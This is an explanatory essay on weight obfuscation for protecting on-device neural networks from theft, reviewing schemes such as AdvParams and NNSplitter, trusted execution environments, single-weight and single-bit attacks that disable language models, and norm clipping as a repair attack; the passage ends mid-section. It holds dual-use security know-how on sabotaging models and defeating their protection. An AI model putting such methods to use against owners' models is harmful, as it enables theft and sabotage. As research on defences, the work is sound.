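# How well obfuscated model weights withstand norm clipping and fine-tuning

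## What it means to obfuscate a model's weights

Weight obfuscation protects a trained neural network against theft. The owner changes some or all of its weights so that anyone who copies the file gets a network that performs badly. The owner keeps the information needed to reverse the change where a thief cannot read it. Owners need this mostly for models that run on hardware they do not control, such as a customer's phone. A thief can try to repair the damaged copy. Two methods that require little computation are norm clipping, which reduces unusually large weights to a chosen limit, and fine-tuning, which trains the copy further on a small amount of data.

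### Weights and layers

A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), describes a trained model as essentially one particular configuration of these values. Anyone who copies the weights and the architecture (the plan of how the units connect) has copied the model.

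A model's units are arranged in layers, and most of the computation in a layer is a single matrix multiplication. The input is a row of numbers X, and the weights form a grid W. The layer computes the product XW, applies a simpler step, and passes the result to the next layer. For example, if X = (2, 1) and the rows of W are (0.5, −1) and (0, 4), the first entry of XW is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1, and the second is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 4 = 2.

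Now suppose the owner raises the top-left weight from 0.5 to 4. The first output becomes 8 instead of 1, and the error carries into every later layer. Someone who knows which weight changed, and by how much, can correct the output without changing the grid. The weight is 3.5 too high and its input is 2, so they subtract 7 from the output. The altered grid is the obfuscated model, and the position and original value of the changed weight are the model secrets. Changing a few weights can also disable a real network. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) changed 275 of the roughly 11 million weights in an image classifier and reduced its accuracy from 93% to 10%, which is equivalent to random guessing among ten classes.

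### Why a model on a device can be copied

Developers put models on devices so that the user's data stays there, answers come faster, and the app works offline. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, add that rules in fields such as health care and finance often restrict sending data to outside servers. But the weights then sit on a machine whose owner can unpack the app and inspect its memory.

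Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how easy the copying is. They collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the phone. In 602 of those (41%), the model was stored in the app as an unencrypted file. Where developers had encrypted the model, the researchers ran the app and copied the decrypted model from memory. By their count, this worked for 66% of the protected apps. Vendors license the same model to many developers, so 18 distinct models obtained this way affected 347 apps.

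That survey is old, and copying is not always so easy. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the same memory technique on several apps, and it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, partly because the tool did not recognise some developers' decryption routines. Custom encryption therefore slows a thief down, but with an improved version of the tool they extracted, modified and repackaged the models in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play.

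File encryption cannot do much more than that, because a processor has to multiply by the actual weights. In *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), a talk for app developers, an Apple engineer explained that the file stays encrypted in storage and in transit, and that the system decrypts the model automatically when the app loads it. The decrypted copy exists only in memory, which is where Sun and colleagues found their models. Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* describes a similar sequence, in which a system service decrypts the model and then hands it to the phone's accelerator chips. With obfuscation, by contrast, the weights in ordinary memory stay altered even while the model runs, and the correction happens somewhere else.

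Obfuscation is a form of active protection, which stops unauthorised people from getting good use out of the model. Passive protection, such as watermarking (putting an identifying mark into the model), leaves a stolen copy working but helps the owner prove the theft afterwards. Zhou, Luo and colleagues rightly object that a watermarked model is still worth stealing, but watermarking and obfuscation serve different purposes. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat proof of ownership as a complement to prevention, for use when prevention has failed.

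### Trusted execution environments

The "somewhere else" is usually a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the device that runs code and stores data where the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't reach them. Arm TrustZone, a version common on phones, switches the processor between a secure and a non-secure state. A hardware controller blocks non-secure programs from reading memory set aside as secure. Even a phone's owner, with full control of the operating system, should not be able to see inside the TEE.

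Limited memory and slow computation are the two obstacles to running the whole model inside a TEE. Zhou, Luo and colleagues put the secure memory available to applications at about 10 MB, but their 11-million-weight classifier needs about 45 MB at four bytes per weight. A TEE also traditionally has no access to the graphics processor (GPU) or other accelerator that makes neural networks fast. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, put the slowdown from shielding a whole model at up to 50 times.

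Language models make both problems worse. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a version of Llama-3-8B that takes up 8 GB, on a class of device with at most 24 GB of memory in total. On their test board, a simple TEE set-up without an accelerator needed 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt (a few hundred words). Their own design loads weights into secure memory as the computation reaches them and lets the TEE use the device's neural processor. With this design, the wait for the first output was on average 5.2% to 28.3% longer than when the model ran outside the TEE. Where a device maker can build such a system, shielding the whole model is a serious alternative to obfuscation, though most work on obfuscation assumes that a TEE can't practically run the whole model.

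Under that constraint, the owner splits the work between the TEE and the GPU. The TEE releases an altered matrix W′ in place of W, the GPU computes XW′, and the TEE recovers XW from the result. XW must stay inside the TEE, because an attacker who saw enough inputs and their correct outputs could solve for W with ordinary algebra.

The correction must also require little computation. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why using the most obvious scheme, which adds an independent random number to every weight. If M is the matrix of random numbers, the obfuscated weights are W′ = W + M. This hides W very well, but to recover XW, the TEE must compute XM and subtract it. For an input of *m* rows and an *n* × *n* matrix, computing XM takes about *mn*² multiplications, the same as computing XW directly, so using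 the GPU saves the TEE no work. If M changes only *k* entries (a sparse mask), the TEE needs only about *mk* multiplications.

Practical schemes therefore give their changes some structure that lets them be reversed with little computation, and an attacker can look for the same structure. The schemes also add running time. *Amulet* (2025), which runs the obfuscated model in ordinary memory and uses the TEE only before and after, reports running times of up to 4.8 times those of an unprotected GPU.

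### What the attacker has

The attacker in this literature is normally the owner of the device, who can already use the model through the app. The model's owner wants to prevent the attacker from making a working copy that runs elsewhere. The protected model is called the victim model, and the copy that the attacker builds to imitate it is called the surrogate model.

Papers usually assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can read every weight outside the TEE but nothing inside it. They also assume that the attacker has only a little data because, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue, someone with plenty could train a competitive model and would have little reason to steal one. The amount varies between papers. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested attackers who hold between 1% and 10% of the original training data, while Zhang and colleagues allow queries to the victim model amounting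 to less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the first budget is up to 5,000 labelled images and the second is fewer than 500, so a result at one budget is weak evidence about the other.

Zhou, Li and colleagues also let their attacker record each version of the weights in schemes that re-obfuscate them with fresh secrets every few rounds. Their attacker also has the public pretrained model that the owner fine-tuned to create the victim model. *NNSplitter*'s threat model does not list such a pretrained model among the attacker's resources.

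All of these papers exclude side-channel attacks, which infer what happens inside the TEE's protected hardware from traces such as timing or power use. If the TEE leaks the model secrets, obfuscating the weights outside it does not protect the owner.

### The two baselines

An attacked model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the obfuscation has failed. If a thief repairs a stolen image classifier until it gets 50% of its answers right, we also need to know how accurate a model the thief could have obtained if the weights had not been obfuscated, and how accurate a model the thief could have obtained without the private weights.

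Those are the two baselines. In the white-box baseline the weights lie unprotected and the attacker simply uses them. In the black-box baseline the whole model sits inside the TEE, and the attacker sees only its answers. Zhang and colleagues let the black-box attacker start from a public model and train it on the answers collected. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, they report these figures on two tasks:

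| Task | Black-box baseline | White-box baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 19.88% | 95.91% |
| UTKFace (faces) | 45.41% | 90.78% |

A surrogate with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has covered about 40% of the distance between the baselines, so the attacker learned a good deal from the exposed weights. On UTKFace, the same accuracy covers about 10% of the distance, and the attacker has done little better than someone who never saw the weights. A surrogate's accuracy therefore has to be judged relative to the gap between the baselines. Perfect obfuscation would hold the attacker to the black-box figure but no lower, because the attacker can always learn something from the model's answers.

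The black-box figure comes from an experiment, so it is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. In several of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attack on their own defence scored a few points below the black-box baseline, which suggests that differences of that size are noise.

Zhou, Li and colleagues also define a stricter, all-or-nothing test. The attacker wins if the surrogate's accuracy is no more than a tolerance δ below the victim's. With δ at five points, the 50% surrogate on CIFAR-10 counts as a win for the defender, although it shows substantial leakage. A scheme can therefore pass this test and still compare poorly with the baselines.

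### The security argument

If an obfuscated model scores 10% when the thief first loads it, we know only that the obfuscation damaged it. The claim that the damage lasts depends on four premises.

1. **The attacker cannot find the changed weights.** If they stood out, by their size or in some other way, the thief could single them out for repair. In *NNSplitter* the original values all lie close to one constant near zero, so a thief who knew the positions would have little left to guess.
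2. **Clipping cannot neutralise the changes.** Norm clipping picks an interval and cuts every weight outside it back to the nearest edge. The thief does not need to know which weights the owner changed, only that the harmful ones tend to be large.
3. **Fine-tuning on limited data cannot restore the model.** Further training adjusts all the weights at once towards correct answers. It can compensate for the damage without ever locating it.
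4. **The attacker knows nothing else that helps.** The most important candidate is the public pretrained model. Fine-tuning often moves weights only slightly, so the public version may show roughly what the private weights looked like before the owner altered them.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue for the first three premises under the headings of stealthiness and resilience, and they ran experiments on clipping and fine-tuning. Experiments can test a given attack at a given data budget, but they cannot show the last premise, that an attacker has no other useful knowledge. Support for that premise has to come from the circumstances of the particular model, such as whether its owner trained it from scratch.

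The argument depends on all four, because each blocks a different way to get a working copy and a thief needs only one. Changes that no statistical test could identify still give no protection if fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled images undoes them. Resistance to fine-tuning gives little protection if a closely related model is public. These methods of attack also need to be tested in combination, since a thief can clip the weights and then fine-tune the result.

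## Disabling a model by changing a few weights

A few dozen well-chosen weight changes can reduce an image classifier to guessing, and in some large language models a single change is enough. Sparse obfuscation, which alters only a tiny fraction of the weights, therefore disables models. The first premise of the security argument is that a thief cannot find the altered weights, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

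### Earlier schemes that build the secret into training

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, introduced passport layers. A passport is a secret set of number arrays. The network combines it with a layer's weights to calculate a scale γ and an offset β, which it then applies to the layer's output:

output = γ × (W ∗ X) + β, where γ = Avg(W ∗ P₁) and β = Avg(W ∗ P₂)

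W is the layer's weights, X is its input, and P₁ and P₂ are the two parts of the passport. The star is convolution, a sliding multiplication that image networks use in place of a matrix product. The owner trains W with the passport in place, so any other passport produces the wrong scale and offset. With random passports, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%.

Fan and colleagues designed passports mainly to settle ownership disputes in which a thief forges a second watermark. Only one of their three schemes requires the passport every time the model runs. In the other two, the distributed model works without it, so they don't control access. The access-control version took 18% to 27% longer to train and about 10% longer to run. An attacker who had the original training data could search for a substitute passport, which restored accuracy to as much as 84% on one classifier (AlexNet), compared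 with about 91% for the genuine passport, and 70% on another (ResNet-18), compared with about 95%. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023) later reported finding valid substitutes with less than 10% of the training data.

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) describes HPNN, a scheme that keeps the secret in a chip instead. It assigns a key bit to each of a small set of units. Where the bit is 1, the hardware flips the sign of the unit's weighted sum. The owner trains the network with these flips in place and publishes the weights, which work properly only on hardware that holds the key. Without the key, accuracy fell by 73 to 80 percentage points.

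But a customer with a working device can extract the key by sending the device inputs and reading its outputs, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*. Their attack finds an input at which a chosen unit's sum is exactly zero, then nudges the input in both directions. ReLU, the network's next step, replaces negative sums with zero, so the device's output changes in only one direction, and that direction reveals the key bit.

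Neither scheme, as published, suits an already trained model. Passports need retraining because the weights have to fit the passport. HPNN also trains with its key, but that step seems avoidable. In Li and colleagues' formula, negating all of a unit's incoming weights and its offset exactly cancels the sign flip, so an owner could convert a finished model. The customer would still need a chip that flips the signs.

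### AdvParams

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AdvParams*, start from a finished model and don't retrain it. Their method adapts a technique for fooling classifiers by changing a few pixels of an image, except that it changes weights instead of pixels. The owner takes 300 labelled images, picks some layers at random and works through them one at a time:

1. Calculate the loss L, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are on the 300 images. Then calculate its gradient, which gives the rate at which L would change if each weight in the layer moved slightly.
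2. Select the weight *w* with the largest gradient, ignoring its sign.
3. Shift that weight by η = θ × sign(∂L/∂*w*) × [max(W) − min(W)], where W is now the set of weights in that layer. Xue and colleagues set θ to 0.07, so the shift is 7% of the layer's range, in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If the new value comes within a margin α of either end of the range, clip it back to the edge of the margin and leave that weight alone from then on. The margin was 3% or 5% of the range.
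5. Repeat until the loss passes a threshold, and move to another layer after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and the margin is 5%. Each shift is 0.14, and the limits are −0.9 and 0.9. A selected weight of 0.1 with a positive gradient moves to 0.24. If the method keeps selecting that weight, it reaches the upper limit after six rounds.

The loss threshold was 12 or 15, depending on the dataset. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so a model must be confidently wrong to reach either threshold. With a threshold of 1, the three models still got 61% to 69% of answers right. Accuracy had stopped falling by a threshold of 12.

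The secret key lists the positions of the changed weights in each layer and the amounts added to them. In one example, the entry (31, 0.668) tells an authorised user to subtract 0.668 from weight 31. Xue and colleagues report these results:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Weights changed | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), DenseNet | 91.01% | 10.36% | 23 | 0.00698% |
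| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), ResNet | 92.02% | 10.86% | 47 | 0.00552% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), AlexNet | 94.85% | 6.94% | 48 | 0.000205% |

The smallest number of changed weights, 23, and the smallest share, 0.000205%, come from different networks. The AlexNet has about 70 times as many weights as the DenseNet but needed only about twice as many changes, so the number required isn't proportional to the model's size.

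Changing weights in a single layer was often enough to disable a model. Changes to the first layer alone reduced the DenseNet's accuracy to 10.75% and the AlexNet's to 12.64%, and changes to layer 22 alone reduced the ResNet's to 9.63%. In the AlexNet, changing weights in any one of the other seven layers had almost no effect.

Xue and colleagues' method needs no special hardware, which they count as an advantage. An authorised user decrypts the model by subtracting the changes, which puts the original weights back in ordinary memory. Against a thief who owns the device, this is no better than encrypting the file. To protect against that thief, the device has to keep the key and subtract the changes inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

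### NNSplitter

*NNSplitter* was designed around that arrangement. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also wanted to keep the model secrets small, so they restricted which weights the owner may change. A mask M marks the eligible ones:

M(*w*) = 1 if |*w* − *c*| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

The owner sets *c* by taking the median weight of each layer and averaging those medians. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *c* is −0.0012 and ε is 0.00008, so the method may change only weights between −0.00128 and −0.00112. These weights are so close to *c* that the TEE can later use *c* in place of their original values. Most layers have many weights near the median, so choosing *c* this way also spreads the changes across the network.

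The owner then looks for the changes ΔW that solve a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise −L(W + ΔW) + λ‖ΔW‖₀, subject to 0.95 × min(W) ≤ *w* + Δ*w* ≤ 0.95 × max(W) for every weight

The first term favors a high loss, which means bad answers. ‖ΔW‖₀ is the number of changed weights, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The constraint keeps every changed value at least 5% inside the original minimum and maximum.

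Even so, a network of millions of weights has a great many eligible positions. Zhou, Luo and colleagues narrow them down by filter. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a layer, and some filters affect the answers far more than others. A second, small neural network, the controller, learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) which filters to choose. In each trial:

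1. The controller picks one or more filters in every layer.
2. The optimiser changes eligible weights inside those filters only.
3. The owner measures the damaged model's accuracy. The reward is the negative of that accuracy, so a worse model earns more.
4. After a batch of trials, the controller makes choices that beat its running average more likely.

The process stops when accuracy no longer falls. The TEE stores the positions and *c*, and corrects the output of the altered filters before the next layer starts. With *c* in place of the original values, restored accuracy equalled the original in seven of nine tests and was 0.01 points lower in the other two.

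The results cover three datasets: CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and two others with ten each. The random control changes the same number of weights and optimises their new values in the same way, but at random positions. The last column comes from an ablation, a test that removes one component of a method. Here the filters are chosen at random instead of by the controller, and the column shows how many more weights the owner must then change to bring accuracy down to guessing level.

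| Dataset | Network | Original accuracy | Weights changed | *NNSplitter* | Random control | Extra weights without controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG-11 | 93.73% | 313 | 10.00% | 92.90% | 53% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18 | 93.71% | 231 | 10.00% | 92.03% | 82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MobileNet-v2 | 93.97% | 340 | 10.00% | 86.41% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 92.39% | 876 | 10.78% | 91.42% | 41% |
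| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.07% | 275 | 10.00% | 91.35% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-v2 | 93.91% | 835 | 10.48% | 78.18% | 36% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 | 70.50% | 782 | 1.34% | 64.34% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 68.28% | 96 | 1.31% | 56.35% | 125% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-v2 | 74.29% | 447 | 1.00% | 50.92% | 90% |

The choice of positions matters, since randomly placed changes lower accuracy by only a point or two in the larger networks on the ten-class tasks. The controller contributes less than one might expect. Without it, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 needs about 499 changes instead of 275, which is still very few. Much of the effect may come from grouping the changes within a few filters, but we can't tell because the random control was not run with this many changes.

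The owner saves secure memory by changing only weights near *c*. For VGG-11 on Fashion-MNIST, 300 changes reduced accuracy to 10.23%. The TEE has to store 300 positions and the single value *c*, or 301 numbers. Storing a separate original value for each weight would have taken 600.

At four bytes per number, this saves about 1.2 kilobytes, which is negligible even in a TEE with only 10 MB for applications. *AdvParams*, which has no such restriction, stores two numbers per changed weight but changes far fewer weights. It stored 94 numbers for its ResNet on CIFAR-10, while *NNSplitter* stored 276 for its ResNet-18. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the restriction reduces storage overall.

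The restriction also lets a thief who finds the positions repair the model at once, because *c* is easy to estimate from the millions of unchanged weights. With *AdvParams*, the thief would also have to work out how far each weight had moved. *NNSplitter*'s security therefore depends even more on keeping the positions secret.

### Whether a thief could find the changed weights

Xue and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the changes are hard to detect. In their plots of each layer, every altered weight lies between the layer's original minimum and maximum. The distribution of all the weights also looks the same before and after the changes, with the same mean and variance.

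We learn very little from comparing the distributions. In the CIFAR-10 model, 47 of 850,864 weights changed, so even if each had crossed the entire range of values, the mean would have moved by less than 0.006% of that range. Almost any change to so few weights would pass this test, however conspicuous the individual weights were.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue that *NNSplitter*'s changes are stealthy because the altered values stay within the original range. They also argue that a thief could use the gradients to trace changes made by a greedy, gradient-ranking method, whereas an optimiser's choices are harder to reverse-engineer. The second argument is plausible, but the paper reports no measurements of stealth and no attempts to reverse-engineer the changes.

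Keeping the altered weights within the normal range defeats only the crudest search, which looks for values larger than any in the original model. The most extreme weight in the network sets that range, and very few weights come close to it. In a layer of a million weights that follow a bell curve, the largest will be about 4.8 standard deviations from the mean, so a limit of 0.95 times the maximum is at about 4.6. Only about seven weights will naturally lie beyond 4.5 standard deviations. If the owner moves 50 weights to the limit, a thief who lists everything beyond 4.5 will find about 57 weights, 50 of them altered.

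Real layers usually have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, and an optimiser doesn't have to push every weight to the limit, so an actual search would produce more false alarms. But Zhou, Luo and colleagues attribute the damage to weights that went from small to large, which is why they tested clipping as an attack. The limits in their formula, as written, also come from the whole network instead of each layer, so an altered weight could be by far the largest in its layer.

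The changes could leave other statistical traces. *NNSplitter* concentrates its changes in a few filters, and a filter with a dozen very large weights would look odd even if each value was unremarkable on its own. *AdvParams* clips weights to an exact limit, so several altered weights in a layer can end up identical. Xue and colleagues mention that some points in their plots overlap for this reason, especially for GTSRB. Exact repeats near the edge of the range should be rare among trained weights stored with many digits, so a thief could search for them.

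The most informative evidence on whether an attacker can locate the altered weights comes from Xue and colleagues' own adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the method but lacks the key. The attacker runs the selection procedure on the encrypted model, calculates the shift that the formula would have applied to each selected weight, and subtracts it. This raised accuracy to 56.28% on Fashion-MNIST, 62.03% on CIFAR-10 and 63.92% on GTSRB, recovering 57% to 65% of the accuracy lost to encryption without any retraining. Xue and colleagues describe the result as robustness because the model remains well short of its original accuracy, but so large a recovery is hard to reconcile with their description of the altered weights as undetectable.

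Accuracy stayed below 20% after pruning, which deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. This is only weak evidence that the changed weights are hard to detect. Most trained weights are close to zero, so a weight shifted by 7% or more of the layer's range will usually be among the larger ones, which pruning removes last.

In a proper test, an attacker would receive the altered file and produce a ranked list of suspicious weights, and evaluators would count how many altered weights appear near the top. Neither paper reports such a test. It should also cover attackers with different knowledge, including a thief who has the public pretrained model.

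### Large language models

Both papers used small image classifiers. Later work shows that much larger language models can fail after even fewer changes, though most of that work is about sabotage or compression rather than protection.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model then wrote gibberish, and its average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 70% to 35%, roughly the level of guessing. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they removed 7,000 other weights, the largest in the model, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They call such a critical weight a super weight and found between one and six in each model they examined.

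A super weight matters because it multiplies a large input and produces an enormous value, which the network carries through all later layers. Without that value, the model strongly favours common words such as "the".

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) searched for the single bit that does the most damage when flipped. Computers store each weight as a string of bits, and flipping one changes the weight's value. They allowed only flips that keep the weight within its layer's original range. For example, if a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, flipping the sign bit of 0.5 is allowed because it gives −0.5, but flipping the top exponent bit gives 32,768, which would be easy to notice.

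Their search resembles that of *AdvParams*. They multiply each weight's gradient by the largest in-range change that a single bit flip can make, rank the results, and test the top 100 candidates on 100 questions. They tried it on seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. With weights in a common 16-bit format, one flip cut every model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from between 53% and 77% to 0%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the damaged models no longer named any of the options. The search took about 12 minutes for the smallest model and 18 for the largest on one high-end GPU.

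These are the best results of three runs, measured on few questions, so they are a weak estimate of average damage. This matters less here because an owner can check the damaged model before releasing it. The damage also carried over to other tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, flips chosen for MMLU reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems to zero, though the models still scored 32% and 41% on an easy science quiz.

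The number of bit flips needed to disable a model depends somewhat on the precision of its weights. When Guo and colleagues stored the main weights as 8-bit integers and attacked only those, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests. In other cases they needed up to seven.

Random damage is usually harmless, as in *NNSplitter*'s control. But in a test reported in *Rotated Robustness* (2026), randomly flipping about 3 bits in every 10,000 occasionally caused OPT-125M, a small language model, to collapse. The researchers replayed the faults one at a time and traced some of these collapses to a single bit.

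Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested how general the super-weight effect is. Zeroing the published super weights in five models raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in each. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by size alone and found no measurable effect. They conclude that the effect isn't universal, but I think their evidence shows only that size is a poor guide to importance. The five models in this second group included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which Guo and colleagues found 52 different single-bit flips that each pushed MMLU accuracy below chance.

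The replication also shows that the measured damage depends on the test. In OLMo-7B, zeroing the super weights raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on the science quiz fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. An owner who looked only at the model's writing would think it was useless, even though a thief could still use it as a fairly good multiple-choice classifier.

Such sensitive weights appeal to an owner because only a handful of numbers have to be kept secret. A zeroed weight is also hard to detect with statistical tests, since a language model has many weights near zero. But a thief may already know where to look, because Yu and colleagues published the coordinates of super weights in common open models. In the instruction-tuned models they examined, such as Llama-2-7B-chat, the super weights were in the same places as in the original models. If an owner fine-tunes one of these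 open models and zeroes its super weight, the location of that weight is therefore probably public. The thief then has to guess only the weight's value, and a rough guess may be enough, since Yu and colleagues found that making super weights somewhat larger slightly improved the models.

Repairing the model may not require the original value. *Superweight surgery*, a forum post, describes zeroing a super weight in OLMo-1B and then training a correction to the matrix row that had contained it. After 400 short training steps on a laptop, perplexity had fallen from 2,884 to 25, compared with 17 before the damage. The correction spread the repair over tens of other entries instead of restoring the missing weight. This was one informal experiment, and the author knew which row to repair and trained against the undamaged model's full output probabilities, which a thief who can only use the app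 might not see.

The owner could choose less well-known weights. Guo and colleagues found between 8 and 53 critical flips per model on MMLU in the 16-bit format, but these cluster. In Llama-3.1-8B, many were in one matrix of layer 1. When the researchers excluded that matrix, they found 18, most of them in the corresponding matrix of layer 0. If the owner alters only one weight, a thief with a shortlist of 100 candidates can try to repair each in turn. Altering several hundred makes such trial and error impractical, because repairing any one of them may bring no visible improvement, but it also leaves many more altered weights for a statistical search to find.

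## Norm clipping as a way to undo the changes

Norm clipping requires the fewest resources of the repair attacks, since it needs no training and hardly any data. *NNSplitter* disables a model mainly by turning small weights into large ones, so clipping should undo some of the damage. *NNSplitter* reports a test in which clipping did so, but accuracy stayed below 50%. That test used one limit for the whole network, which is a crude way to look for unusual weights.

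### The clipping formula

Zhou, Luo and colleagues define the interval of permitted values as

interval = *t* × [min(W′), max(W′)]

W′ is the set of all weights in the obfuscated model, and *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that the thief chooses. Clipping lowers any weight above the interval to the upper bound and raises any weight below it to the lower bound. Setting *t* = 1 leaves the weights unchanged, while *t* = 0 makes every weight zero, so the network gives the same answer to every input.

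The thief can read the minimum and maximum weights from the stolen file. They are the same as in the original model, because *NNSplitter* alters only weights near the middle of the distribution and keeps the new values inside the original range. To choose *t*, the thief can try 20 values and check each on a hundred labelled images, which is enough to distinguish chance accuracy from 40% accuracy.

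### Where the idea comes from

A norm is the length of a list of numbers, so the list (3, 4) has norm 5. For a single weight, the norm is its size without the sign. The name "norm clipping" suits the original technique, which shortens whole lists, better than the version Zhou, Luo and colleagues adapted from it.

That technique comes from *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which describes a way to protect image classifiers against adversarial patches. An adversarial patch is a printed sticker that makes a classifier give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice, such as "toaster", wherever in the picture it appears. A classifier computes a list of numbers, the feature vector, for each region of an image. The researchers noticed that this vector's norm, or magnitude, is unusually large where the patch is. The networks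 they studied average the vectors before classifying the image, so one vector with a very large norm can determine the result.

The norm-clipping defence shortens any vector longer than α times the average length in its layer, without changing its direction. With α = 1.1, the accuracy of ResNet-50 on images with adversarial patches rose from 0.3% to about 60%, even though the attacker had designed the patches against the defended network. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 73.3%.

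This doesn't show that clipping weights will repair an obfuscated model. The defence works because a patch affects only a small part of the image, so its vectors are unusually long compared with the rest. An altered filter acts on the whole image and could lengthen all the vectors, raising the average too.

Range restriction, a defence against hardware faults, is a closer parallel. A stray particle can flip a bit while a chip is calculating and turn a small number into an enormous one. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, run the intact network on a sample of its training data and record the largest values that pass between its layers. Afterwards, their software reduces anything larger to the recorded maximum. The faulty number is still wrong, but the error is usually too small to change the network's answer.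 In six image classifiers, the share of injected faults that changed the answer fell from 14.92% to 0.44% on average, with no loss of accuracy.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite this work when they say that range restriction easily removes very large weight changes. Strictly, the method limits the values computed from the weights and assumes that error correction keeps the weights intact. The principle probably carries over to limiting the weights, but these tests used random faults, whereas an optimiser selected *NNSplitter*'s changes to do damage while staying within the normal range.

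Two other techniques have similar names but act only during training. Gradient clipping limits the size of gradients to keep training stable. In federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model, the server may limit the size of each device's update so that no single device has too much influence.

### A worked example

In a layer whose weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, for example, the owner could raise a weight from −0.001 to 0.475, the highest value *NNSplitter* allows (0.95 times the layer's maximum). The weight would then be 0.476 too high.

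The thief clips with *t* = 0.6, which limits weights to between −0.3 and 0.3 and moves the altered weight to 0.3. That weight is still 0.301 too high, so 63% of the original error remains. Clipping also moves every normal weight outside this range to the nearest limit.

The number of normal weights affected depends on how they are distributed. Suppose the layer has a million weights that follow a bell curve, as in the earlier example:

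| *t* | Altered weight after clipping | Share of its error left | Normal weights cut, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 84% | 120 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 63% | 4,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 42% | 55,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 21% | 337,000 |

Because the original value was close to zero, the share of the error left after clipping is roughly *t* / 0.95. This share shrinks steadily as *t* falls, but the number of normal weights clipped grows much faster. At *t* = 0.6, the harm to each of these weights is mild, with an average loss of about 0.03. At *t* = 0.2, a third of the layer's weights end up at one end of the interval or the other, which erases the difference between medium and large weights.

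### The experiment

Zhou, Luo and colleagues applied the formula to obfuscated models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As they lowered *t*, accuracy rose to a peak below 50% and then fell.

The example explains both halves of this curve. Accuracy rises while clipping shrinks the large errors in the altered weights and does little harm to the normal ones. Zhou, Luo and colleagues add that a narrower interval clips more of the altered weights. If so, the optimiser can't have pushed all of them to the limit, because clipping would then affect them all as soon as *t* fell below 0.95. Accuracy declines once the harm to normal weights outweighs the repair. It must eventually return to guessing level, because every weight is zero at *t* = 0.

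Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tightened the limits in a network that steers a car. When the limits covered all the sampled values, 2.23% of faults caused a steering error of more than 120 degrees, compared with 0.27% when the limits covered 99.9% of the values. But the average steering error without faults rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, and to 4.88 degrees when the limits covered only 98%.

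Zhou, Luo and colleagues interpret the peak accuracy below 50% as resilience. Whether that interpretation is fair depends on the dataset and on how far below 50% the peak was. The original models were far more accurate on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, so a peak just under 50% would mean that clipping had recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 but about 70% of it on CIFAR-100.

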